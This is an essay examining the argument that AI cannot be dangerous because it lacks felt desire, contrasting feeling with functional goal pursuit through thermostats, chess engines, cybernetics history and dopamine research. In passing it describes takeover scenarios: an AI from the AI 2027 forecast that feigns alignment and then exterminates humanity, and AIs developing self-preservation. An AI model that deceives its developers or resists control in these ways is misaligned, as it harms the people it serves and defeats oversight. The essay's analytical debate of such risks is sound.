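# "The AI doesn't really want anything": functional goal pursuit, felt desire and catastrophic risk

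## The reassurance and the inference it rests on

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think a future system could kill most of humanity, or permanently take control from it, without anyone telling the system to. A common reassurance is that an AI doesn't really want anything, because it is a machine that feels nothing and so has no reason to turn against people. Critics such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell reply that a system needs only to pursue goals, as a chess engine does, to be dangerous. Much of the dispute is about what "want" means, which is a philosophical question, and some of it is about how existing AI systems behave, which people can test.

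A much-quoted version of the reassurance comes from Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he wrote that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning the mistake of crediting a thing with a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argued that billions of years of evolution primed animals for a battle to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. Later that month, Fortune (2023) repeated the sentence about wanting. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, written by an investor, gave that sentence a high chance of winning any prize for packing the most questionable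 assumptions into a short sentence.

That was more than three years ago, and Andreessen's view of what AI can do has changed a lot since. Hale (2026), in *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, reported him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level in every area, had already arrived. This is consistent with his 2023 essay, because the reassurance concerns what AI wants, and a person can accept it while thinking AI very capable. His firm has also reissued a conversation from the same month as the essay, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which he explains further why he thinks fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

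People were still making the argument in autumn 2026, though more often in part than in full. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many sceptics responded. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argued that the common picture of an AI uprising comes from people's habit of attributing to machines emotions and drives that machines lack. Norman Lewis, in spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), denied that even the most advanced models think or reason as humans do. Others objected without discussing whether AI wants anything. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the AI industry itself had imposed the story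 of AI destroying humanity and that journalists had let it set the terms of the debate.

### The argument in steps

Andreessen's sentence moves quickly, and it leaves things out. Written out at length, the reassurance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has no felt desire.
2. What has no felt desire pursues no goals.
3. What pursues no goals will not cause a catastrophe of its own accord.
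4. So AI will not cause a catastrophe of its own accord.

Felt desire is wanting that somebody experiences, as a thirsty person experiences wanting water. It requires phenomenal consciousness, the philosophers' term for having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature or system. Anyone who is sure that AI is not conscious must therefore accept step 1. Someone who thinks AI might be conscious could still accept it for other reasons, since a creature might have experiences (perhaps it only sees colours) and desire nothing.

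Steps 2 and 3 refer to functional goal pursuit, which is behaviour that some process selects because it brings about an outcome, and that adapts when circumstances change so that it still brings about that outcome. The process might be a search through possible actions, training, or natural selection. Navigation software pursues a goal in this sense, because when a driver misses a turning, it finds another route to the same address. A stone rolling downhill also ends up somewhere predictable, but it doesn't pursue a goal in this sense, because a wall across the slope would stop it. The definition doesn't imply that a system has feelings or that it lacks them.

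People seldom state step 2 in conversation. They usually say that AI doesn't want anything, and that a thing that doesn't want anything won't set out to harm us, so AI won't set out to harm us. "Want" changes meaning between the two premises, though the argument looks complete. In the first premise it means felt desire, which is why the premise seems true simply because AI is a machine. In the second it has to mean functional goal pursuit, because that premise is plausible on the grounds that a thing steering towards no outcome at all won't steer towards a terrible one.

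If "want" always means felt desire, the second clause means that nothing without feelings will ever work against human beings, which a listener will no longer accept without argument. If "want" always means functional goal pursuit, the second clause is easy to accept again, but the first becomes a claim about how certain systems behave. Checking that claim requires examining the systems, and saying "it's only a machine" is not enough. Step 2 connects the two meanings. Once a speaker states this step openly, the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but the premises still need to be checked.

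Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, makes a related distinction between two readings of "AI wants the reward". The first describes outward behaviour that fulfils an aim, of which human wanting is one example. The second likens the AI to a human, either weakly, to help predict what it will do, or strongly, as if it were human in every respect. Cheung thinks only the strong likeness is a fallacy, and that it misleads in both directions. One person reasons that the AI won't go to great lengths over a stupid test because no human would. Another reasons that the word "want" must be wrong because the AI isn't human.

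In his essay, before he turns to the dangers of AI, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of the essay, called this a bait-and-switch in which AI has human virtues when the subject is its benefits and is only code when the subject is its risks. A defender could answer that "compassionate" is shorthand for how the tutor behaves, such as never losing its temper with a slow pupil. That seems a fair defence, but people who say that an AI wants something could then use "wants" as shorthand in the same way.

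The numbered steps differ from Andreessen's own argument. He argues from the premise that AI is not alive, and his passage on killer AI does not mention feeling. Life could be linked to wanting either because living things (or some of them) feel or because they are the products of a long competition to survive. Andreessen relies on the second link. The numbered steps use the first because most people meet the reassurance as "it's a machine, it feels nothing." The evolutionary version needs a different second step, that only evolution produces drives, and that claim needs to be examined separately.

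### Which systems, and which danger

The AI in most of these exchanges is a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. A company trains the model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to give useful answers. In 2023, Andreessen described AI as a program that takes input, processes it and generates output. That description fits a language model quite well when it is answering a single question.

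A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops the loop. Each turn is still input and output, but each output now alters the next input, so the system can try something, detect that it failed and try something else. Someone who finds the reassurance convincing for a chatbot may therefore need to reconsider it for an agent, even when both run on the same model.

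The danger at issue is catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, that is, from a system that pursues outcomes its developers and users did not intend. One example comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have aligned it. It brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and finally kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because the remaining humans have become "too much of an impediment". Scott Alexander, one of the forecast's co-authors, has put the probability that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, quotes the forecast in order to dispute it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and told Alexander in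 *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that he thinks most such scenarios preposterous.

In steps 3 and 4, "of its own accord" means that no person intended the harm. The AI need not have free will or have invented its task. If a company tells a system to make paperclips and the system turns human bodies into raw material (the scenario that Pinker singles out as preposterous), the company gave the order but did not intend the result, so the AI caused the catastrophe of its own accord.

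The reassurance does not cover misuse by people. If a terrorist uses an AI to design a weapon, the terrorist supplies the motive, and the AI need not want anything. Andreessen accepts only one of the five risks he considers, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and he proposes to address it with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, also fears other people armed with AI more than he fears AI itself.

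Franzen, however, has a different reason for calm about AI itself. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value its continued existence. This presupposes an AI that values something, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI wants nothing at all. Some sceptical arguments don't depend on whether AI has feelings. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) criticises the thesis that an AI which reliably achieves its goals, almost whatever they are, will tend to take control away from humans. Someone could accept that criticism in full and still think that AI systems pursue goals, or even have feelings.

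### Four things a speaker may be denying

"The AI doesn't want anything" can express at least four different denials, and a speaker may slip from one to another without noticing.

The speaker may be denying that the system feels any urge, longing or satisfaction, which is step 1. Lewis's denial that models think or reason "as humans do" is related but different. It concerns thought more than desire, and the qualification leaves open that models do something comparable in their own way.

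Or the speaker may be denying that AI has malice, meaning hatred of human beings or a wish to see them suffer. Films about killer robots often give the robots malice, and Andreessen had such films in mind when he wrote of software that would "spring to life and decide to murder the human race". But the two scenarios that Pinker mocks contain no malice. The AI in *AI 2027* removes people much as a builder removes frogs by draining a marsh, and the paperclip maker uses human atoms as material. Someone who denies malice may therefore not yet disagree with someone who fears these scenarios.

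A third denial is that AI has evolved drives to survive, dominate rivals and gather resources. The subtitle of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces stories of an AI with a will to survive back to the people who tell them. The notes for Pinker's late-November appearance on Michael Shermer's podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), include the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. This denial rules out only certain inherited goals. It leaves open whether AI has other goals, or acquires similar ones in another way.

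Finally, a speaker may deny that AI pursues goals of any kind. This is by far the strongest of the four denials about danger, because it is the only one that can be used directly in step 3. The other three are compatible with a system that has no feelings, grudges or inherited instincts but still adjusts what it does until some outcome comes about. Andreessen's sentence contains more than one of these denials. "It doesn't have goals" denies goal pursuit, his next clause denies a wish to kill, and his reason, that AI is not alive, recalls his remarks about evolution a few lines earlier. The opening words, "AI doesn't want", could mean any of the four.

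### Where the argument can be attacked or defended

Steps 2 and 3 are independent of each other. Russell's reply is aimed at step 2, and so, in effect, is the second half of Cashmore's case. Cashmore accepts step 1, saying that machines lack human emotions and drives. But he points out that on Darwin's theory a lifeform can survive without any conscious desire to do so, and that an unfeeling AI which modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies towards self-preservation. A defender of step 2 might answer that only beings that care how things turn out have goals in the proper sense, and that a machine's apparent goals are really those of its designers. But if only a feeling being can have a "goal", the word must mean the same in step 3, and the claim that things without goals are safe needs a new defence.

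Step 3 can fail even if step 2 is true. A language model might pursue nothing and merely continue a story about a villainous AI, while the software around it carries out the villain's commands. The system could then do damage even though no part of it has a goal. However, a defender of step 3 could argue that a catastrophe as large as human extinction would meet resistance at every stage, and that only a system that kept adjusting its behaviour towards an outcome could overcome that much resistance.

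Showing that a step fails would not show that AI is dangerous. Step 3 is that things without goals are safe, and it does not follow that things with goals are dangerous. Navigation software, for example, pursues a goal and has not caused a catastrophe. Jacobs thinks that Andreessen never gave a rational response to the claim that AI might kill everyone, but he does not believe there is a plausible scenario in which it does. The case for danger needs its own premises about capability and about which goals a system would pursue. Step 2 is the easier of the two disputed steps to begin with, because engineers have long built machines that seem to steer towards outcomes and that hardly anyone thinks have feelings.

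## How a thermostat and a chess engine pursue goals

A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, and a good chess program beats almost everyone who plays against it. Few people think either has feelings. If they still pursue goals, then step 2 of the reassurance (anything without felt desire pursues no goals) is false as a general claim, whether or not it holds for language models.

### A thermostat set to 20 degrees

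Suppose someone sets a heater's thermostat to 20°C. Its thermometer reads 18.5°C. The thermostat compares this reading with the setting, and the error is 1.5 degrees. It switches the heater on if the air is a degree or more too cold, switches it off if the air is a degree or more too warm, and otherwise leaves it as it is. It keeps taking readings and applying the same rule, so the heater runs until the thermometer reaches 21°C and comes on again when the room cools to 19°C.

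Engineers call this a feedback loop because the heat that the thermostat switches on changes its next reading. The feedback is negative because it reduces the error. If the thermostat instead turned the heater on in a warm room and off in a cold one, the feedback would be positive and the error would grow.

If someone opens a window in January, the air cools faster and the heater stays on longer. The thermostat can't detect windows and doesn't need to, because anything that cools the air produces the same kind of error. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning would do the same thing whether the window was open or shut.

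During the Second World War, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used loops of this kind to define purpose. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of an attempt by two of them to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. The three researchers admitted that this definition was vague, so they marked off a narrower class of behaviour that is controlled by the remaining error, the difference between the object's present state and the goal.

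A torpedo that steers by signals from its target belongs to this class. A clock does not, although its designer had a purpose, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A gun is also excluded, because a soldier can either aim it at something or fire it at random. The definition refers only to an object's inputs and outputs, so it applies to machines and animals alike and implies nothing about feeling.

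The comparison with animals also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. A patient with damage to the cerebellum may look quite normal at rest. But when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. A machine that chases a moving light will miss it in the same way if it corrects too strongly.

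The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised this account in 1950. He argued that an observer can't pick out the goal of a lifeless thing's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We say that the thermostat's goal is a room at 20 degrees because that is what we bought it for. He also pointed out that Perry had reviewed a nearly identical view in 1917, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, with the thermostat among his examples. Taylor himself held that purposive behaviour requires a desire and a belief, but he used both words so broadly that a purpose need not be felt. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never gave the chair a thought, and Taylor made a similar allowance for desire.

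I think his objection is about half right. An observer who knew nothing about people could still discover that the thermostat holds something steady, by warming and cooling the room and seeing what it counteracts. But if a child holds a candle under the thermostat, the heater goes off and stays off while the rest of the room gets colder, because the thermostat regulates only the temperature at its own thermometer. Keeping the room at 20 degrees is the owner's goal, and the thermostat serves it only as long as nobody interferes with the air near the thermometer.

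### A chess engine choosing a move

A chess engine chooses a move by working out what could follow each option. Its possible moves, the opponent's replies, the engine's replies to those and so on branch like a tree, so programmers call this game-tree search. The table below shows a small tree, with three moves for the engine and two replies to each. The scores count pawns from the engine's side, with a rook worth 5 and a queen worth 9.

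| Engine's move | Score at once | After the opponent's best answer | After a weaker answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook | +5 | −4 | +5 |
| Quiet knight move | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Queen retreats | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Taking the rook gains 5 points immediately, but another piece guards the rook. If the opponent uses that piece to take the queen, the engine has gained 5 points and lost 9, which leaves it at −4. The engine calculates as if the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the engine, so it values each move at the lowest score that any reply can produce: −4 for the capture, +1 for the quiet knight move and −1 for the retreat. It then plays the move with the highest value, which here is the knight move. In symbols, if *s*(*m*, *r*) is the score after move *m* and reply *r*, the engine plays the *m* for which the minimum of *s*(*m*, *r*) over all replies is largest.

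If the knight move is unavailable, for instance because one of the engine's own pawns is on the square the knight needs, the engine retreats its queen, because −1 is better than −4. If instead the piece guarding the rook is removed, taking the rook no longer scores −4, and the engine takes it. The programmer didn't have to write an instruction for any of these cases. The same search gives a different move in each because a different move leads to the best score.

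Real engines look much further ahead, though not to the end of the game. Wiener (1960) explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a player can consider every possibility in noughts and crosses but not in draughts (checkers), so a machine must rely on estimates. The simplest machines he described give fixed weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move, then play the legal move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops playing from time to time to work out, from the record of past games, which weights would have corresponded best to winning.

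The search and the scores are separate parts of the program. If a programmer typed 1 instead of 9 as the value of a queen, the search would work as well as before, but the engine would trade its queen for two pawns whenever it could.

### What makes this goal pursuit

In both machines, the outcome explains the action. The heater is on because heating brings the thermometer back towards 20 degrees, and the engine moved its knight because of the position that the move leads to. A present error causes the thermostat to act, and the engine acts on a score it has already calculated for a position that may come about, so the future doesn't have to cause the present. Rosenblueth and colleagues explicitly set aside that idea of backward causation, which had discredited talk of purpose.

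Both systems also change their means when something gets in the way. The thermostat runs the heater for longer when the window is open, and the engine finds another move when the knight's planned move is blocked. A clock fails this test, because if someone holds its hands still for ten minutes, it stays ten minutes slow.

The thermostat fits the definition of functional goal pursuit less clearly than the chess engine does. If someone wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would turn the air conditioner on in a cold room and leave it on as the room got colder. The engineer connected it to a heater because heaters warm rooms, and nothing inside the thermostat compares the results of its actions, whereas the chess engine does compare the results of its moves. Both still count as functional goal pursuit, since the process that selects the behaviour may lie in the machine or in its history,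 but the difference matters when somebody changes the surroundings.

One way to grade goal pursuit is by the range of means a system can use to reach its goal. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) described a heating fault that left the upstairs of his house too hot. A controller kept signalling for the flow of hot water to stop, but the valve had stuck. To work around this, the household turned off the whole system until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. The heating system was physically able to do this too, but nothing in it could detect that its signal had failed and try another way. A chess engine usually has dozens of legal moves, and in effect it considers them all afresh at every turn.

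Systems also differ in foresight. Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows whatever it reacts to. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be. A person throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both. The thermostat predicts nothing, so the heating stays off until the room has cooled to 19 degrees, even when a weather forecast would have given hours of warning. The chess engine predicts its opponent's replies and its own replies to those.

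Foresight depends in turn on what the system models. On their account, a bloodhound following a trail can't head off its quarry because it can smell where the quarry went but not when. A thermostat's only information about the world is a single number. A chess engine has a complete model of the board and the rules but no model of the room, the electricity supply or its opponent, which is one reason it is harmless.

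### Whether this is only a way of speaking

Someone might accept all the mechanical details so far and still say that "goal" is a figure of speech. The best-known version of this dispute is more about beliefs than goals, and it began with McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined "artificial intelligence".

McCarthy held that describing a machine in mental terms is legitimate when the description expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He gave the thermostat only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He conceded that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and said he insisted on them partly to provoke. He later compared leaving out such simple cases to starting the number system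 at two.

The philosopher John Searle disagreed. In an anecdote that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces, he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and getting the list of three in reply. He said he admired McCarthy's courage. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle explained such talk as metaphor. He argued that we naturally say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our own purposes, but the door knows nothing. If the thermostat really had beliefs, he added, then so would telephones and light switches, and a science of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from everything else.

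McCarthy denied that this followed, and his criteria do exclude a good deal. He preferred the description that explains a machine's behaviour with the fewest beliefs, so he would ascribe none to a stone that does nothing. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are far more complicated than thermostats. Searle wrote that he would assert without argument that thermostats have no beliefs. He did argue for the wider claim that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols that he couldn't read. His written answers might be as good as a native speaker's, but he would still understand no Chinese.

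Even if Searle is right, suppose the symbols passed into the room recorded chess positions and the instructions were those of a strong engine. The man inside might not know he was playing chess, but his replies would beat most opponents. They would also change in response to the opponent's moves so as to still reach checkmate. Searle's argument is about what a system understands, so it does not rule out functional goal pursuit.

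The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the matter from the side of the opponent. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting a chess computer:

- From the physical stance, one traces the electrical effects of each input through the circuits. This would work in principle but would be hopelessly laborious.
- From the design stance, one works through the program, assuming that every part does its job. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for this, even for their designers.
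- From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as having information and goals, asks what the most rational move would be, and expects that move.

Dennett observed that the intentional stance works when no other way of predicting the machine is manageable, whether or not the machine is conscious. The predictions are the same whether the things ascribed to it are called "beliefs" or "belief-analogues". He also held that whether something is an intentional system depends on who is trying to predict it. This may seem to support Searle's argument, since it makes the goals depend on the observer, but the observer's choice of description doesn't change what the machine does. Dennett noted that an opponent who declines to take this stance will still have to "accept its checkmates". Likewise, anyone can make the engine switch from the knight move to the queen's retreat by blocking a square,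 however they describe the engine.

*Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981) recounts how the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet no line in the rival program specified this goal, and the tendency came from the combined effect of many other instructions. Failing to find a stated goal in a program is therefore poor evidence that the program doesn't pursue it.

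### Whether "goal" becomes trivial

If a thermostat has a goal, perhaps everything does, and then saying that an AI has goals is uninformative. The stone, the clock and the timer all fail the test, which answers part of this worry. But even if the word "goal" doesn't apply to everything, it could still add nothing to the description of the things it does apply to.

Describing a single thermostat as having a goal adds very little. Anyone who knows that the heater comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21 can predict everything the thermostat will do, and learns nothing more from hearing that it is trying to keep the room comfortable. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett argued that talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only where it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat's episodes already have something obvious in common, a low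 reading followed by heat, so they don't meet this condition. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* similarly notes that one can describe a hammer as an agent without learning anything new about it. McCarthy had a partial answer, which is that thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, so the mechanical description varies between them while the description in terms of beliefs and a goal stays the same.

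A chess engine satisfies Bennett's condition easily. Suppose you leave your queen where a bishop can take it in one game, a knight in another and a pawn in a third. The captures involve different pieces and different movements, and a description of the engine's circuits would not show what they have in common. Assuming that the engine is trying to win lets you predict all three, even for an engine from another company whose code you have never seen. It also lets a beginner facing a strong engine be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict every move could play as well as the engine.

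The description can also be wrong, which suggests that it has content. Wiener reported that the draughts programs of his day could beat the people who had programmed them but were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because most used the same strategy at every stage of the game. Someone who knew only that such a program was trying to win would have expected a quick finish, and would have needed to know its design to predict the slow one. Similarly, the more particular goal predicts the rival program's adventurous use of its queen better than the general goal does.

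The word "goal" is meaningful, but it covers a very wide range, from the thermostat's minimal goal to the chess engine's richer one. Researchers can try to measure how much the word helps explain a particular system's behavior.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Seventeen years after he helped define purpose for machines, Wiener warned that people might give them the wrong purpose. He made this warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* presents him as a forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn of AI catastrophe today.

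Wiener began by arguing, against a popular view, that a machine can produce things nobody put into it, so people may not always remain in control. His example was a draughts program that learned. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat its programmer, using tactics and even weights that the programmer had not foreseen. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make. But because machines work much faster than people, people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished.

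Wiener then described a bottle factory whose program aims at maximum productivity. It might bankrupt the owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might win on points even though the country didn't survive, if the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted. He compared such machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he concluded, they need to make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

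Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known draughts program that learned, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote, in a passage preserved in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any "intentions" it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he thought, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

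Much of this can be true without answering Wiener. The bottle factory in his story has no will, and things go wrong because the owner wanted profit while the program aimed at bottles. Samuel could say that the program's aim was the programmer's intention "as specified in advance", but the mistake is in the specification, as it would be if someone typed 1 for the value of a queen. His remark helps to settle who is to blame, since it leads back to a person, but it doesn't solve the owner's problem of having a warehouse full of bottles.

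"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" also has two meanings. Everything Samuel's program did had been put in, in the sense that it followed from its instructions and the games it played. But Samuel hadn't chosen the weights it arrived at, and he couldn't have predicted the moves that beat him. The ambiguity persisted after the exchange. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) wrote that a computer can compare, assess and then judge, and also that its conclusions follow logically from the data and program fed into it. Both statements are correct, but they leave open whether the programmer will like the conclusions.

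Samuel offers a choice between magic and an illusory will, but the thermostat and his own program fit neither option. Each adjusts what it does to bring about an outcome, through a mechanism that involves no magic, and one can accept this without taking a view about human will. His account also assumes that a programmer specifies the rules by which a machine derives its subsidiary intentions. That was true of the search in a draughts program, less true of its learned weights, and even less true of a language model, whose training produces billions of weights that no person chose.

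## What feeling adds to wanting

A thirsty person and a chess engine both keep adjusting what they do until they get a result, but only the person feels a craving. A defender of step 2 can accept this description of the engine and still say that real wanting requires the craving, and that a machine without it only behaves as if it wants something. Whether that is right depends partly on the disputed philosophical question of what desire is, and partly on what feeling does in the creatures that have it, which psychologists can test.

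### What makes something a desire

Suppose Nora wants tea. She will probably get some, feel good about having it, think well of the idea and find her thoughts returning to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to introduce the most widely held theory of desire, which holds that only her disposition to get the tea is essential and the rest tends to come with it. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, described an account of this sort as identifying desire by its role, which is to combine with belief and produce action, and not by any particular feeling.

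On this theory, a machine that feels nothing can have desires if something in it functions as a belief. A chess engine's record of the position does so at least in part, because the engine would choose a different move if the record put a bishop on a different square. A thermostat is a much weaker case, and Searle denied that it has beliefs at all. Anyone who says an AI can't want things because it has no feelings is therefore rejecting the most widely held theory of desire, and needs a reason for doing so.

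One possible reason is that a disposition to act doesn't seem to be enough for desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Many people would say that he has a strange compulsion rather than a desire. If they are right, desire requires something more, and philosophers disagree about what. *Desire* (Schroeder 2006) lists pleasure and reward-based learning as the main alternatives to action.

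If desire requires pleasure, Nora wants tea because she is disposed to enjoy having or imagining it. A system that can't feel pleasure would then have no desires, however well it acts. Of all the theories, this one fits the reassurance best, but it gives no reason to expect an unfeeling system to act less effectively. Step 2 follows only if nothing can pursue goals without desires of this kind, and the chess engine is a counterexample because it finds the knight move without taking pleasure in winning.

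Schroeder has defended the view that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, in the sense of reward that drives learning. When Nora gets her tea, whatever she did to get it becomes a little more likely next time. Pleasure usually accompanies this learning, but the theory doesn't require it. A draughts program like Samuel's learns in roughly this way, although Schroeder also requires that the learner represent the thing that rewards it. A chess engine with fixed piece values learns nothing from winning, so on this theory it has no desire to win.

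Under the reward theory, an AI trained with rewards might have desires while it is learning and lose them when developers stop training it, even though its behavior stays exactly the same. Anyone reassured by that loss would be relying on a fact about the system's future learning rather than on how it would act now.

Quinn's man may be missing a different ingredient, since he sees nothing good in what he does. A reference text from EPFL, a Swiss university, notes that desires present their objects in a favourable light, and that some philosophers take this to be their essence. Whether a machine can have desires on this view depends on what it means for something to appear good. If the appearance has to be an experience, an unfeeling system has no desires, but if a ranking of options is enough, the engine's scores of +1 for the knight move and −1 for the retreat come close to qualifying. Calling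 a score an appearance of goodness is a stretch, and a defender of this view may well refuse to do it, but the engine will play the knight move either way.

A philosopher can therefore consistently say that an unfeeling system pursues goals but desires nothing. The dispute over Nora is about which of her tendencies should be called "desire". It would bear more directly on machines if feeling turned out to steer people and animals towards what they pursue, because a machine without feeling might then lack something it needs to pursue goals.

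### Rats that stopped eating but still reacted to sugar

In the 1980s, most psychologists and neuroscientists thought that pleasure guided behavior and that dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others, produced the pleasure. Drugs that block dopamine make animals gradually stop working for food, as though they no longer enjoyed it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalled that he had mostly shared this view until his own experiments on rats contradicted it.

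Berridge needed to measure whether a rat likes a taste without relying on whether it chooses to eat. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste, and gape and shake their heads at a bitter one. Rats similarly stick out their tongues and lick their paws after sugar, and gape and flail their forelimbs after bitter quinine. Berridge calls the process behind these reactions "liking" and the process that makes an animal go after a reward "wanting". He keeps both words in quotation marks to signal that the processes may occur with or without conscious feeling.

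Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine-producing cells, and 10 others with the same fluid without the poison. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve beside a full bowl, so the researchers fed them by tube. Twelve of the poisoned rats ate nothing voluntarily throughout the study, which ended 17 days after surgery, and the results concern those twelve. On average they had lost 90% of the dopamine in one of the two brain regions the researchers measured and 74% in the other. Three had lost more than 99% in both.

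From the eighth day, the researchers put a millilitre of sugar water or quinine solution into each rat's mouth once a day, filmed its face and counted its reactions. The rats that had stopped eating reacted to both tastes much as the healthy rats did. By this measure, they still "liked" sugar although they no longer "wanted" any food.

These reactions might be reflexes from the lower brain, which would continue even if the rest of the brain had become indifferent to food. To test this, Berridge and Robinson gave the poisoned rats a new, pleasant taste paired with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The poisoned rats learned to react to the taste with aversion, as healthy rats do, and rats can't make this switch without their forebrains. A sedative that makes healthy rats react to tastes with more "liking" had the same effect on the poisoned ones.

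Those rats liked without wanting. Step 2 is about the opposite case, in which something pursues a result without enjoying it. An earlier experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein comes closer to that. When they passed a current through an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, the rats ate avidly for as long as it was on. Their faces showed no extra "liking" and, if anything, more aversion, as though the food tasted slightly worse.

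Berridge reports that later research on people found a similar pattern. Drugs that block dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted more of a food or drug, but not their ratings of how much they liked it. At least 15% of patients with Parkinson's disease who take certain drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors begin to gamble, shop or pursue other activities compulsively. They don't seem to enjoy these activities any more than before, and the compulsions typically decline when they reduce or stop the medication. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* makes a related argument about addiction. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive, so if dopamine caused pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and might manage with less, but this doesn't happen in addiction.

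Other researchers dispute parts of this. Rats lick in bursts, and the bursts are shorter when the sugar water is weaker. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor also shortens the bursts, which suggests that it does blunt pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies that licking also depends on "wanting", because the rat has to approach the spout and drink, whereas the facial test puts the liquid straight into its mouth. That defence is reasonable, but it is less convincing because it also lets supporters of the theory discount almost any measure that disagrees with theirs.

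*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out a rival theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in which a single specification of what counts as a reward leads an animal both to work for the reward and to react emotionally on getting it. He argues that this is efficient for evolution, because genes need to specify each goal only once. If he is right, wanting and liking have a common root in animals, and the separation that Berridge found is less fundamental than it looks. But this would not show that a machine must have both wanting and liking, since engineers don't have to build machines the way evolution built animals.

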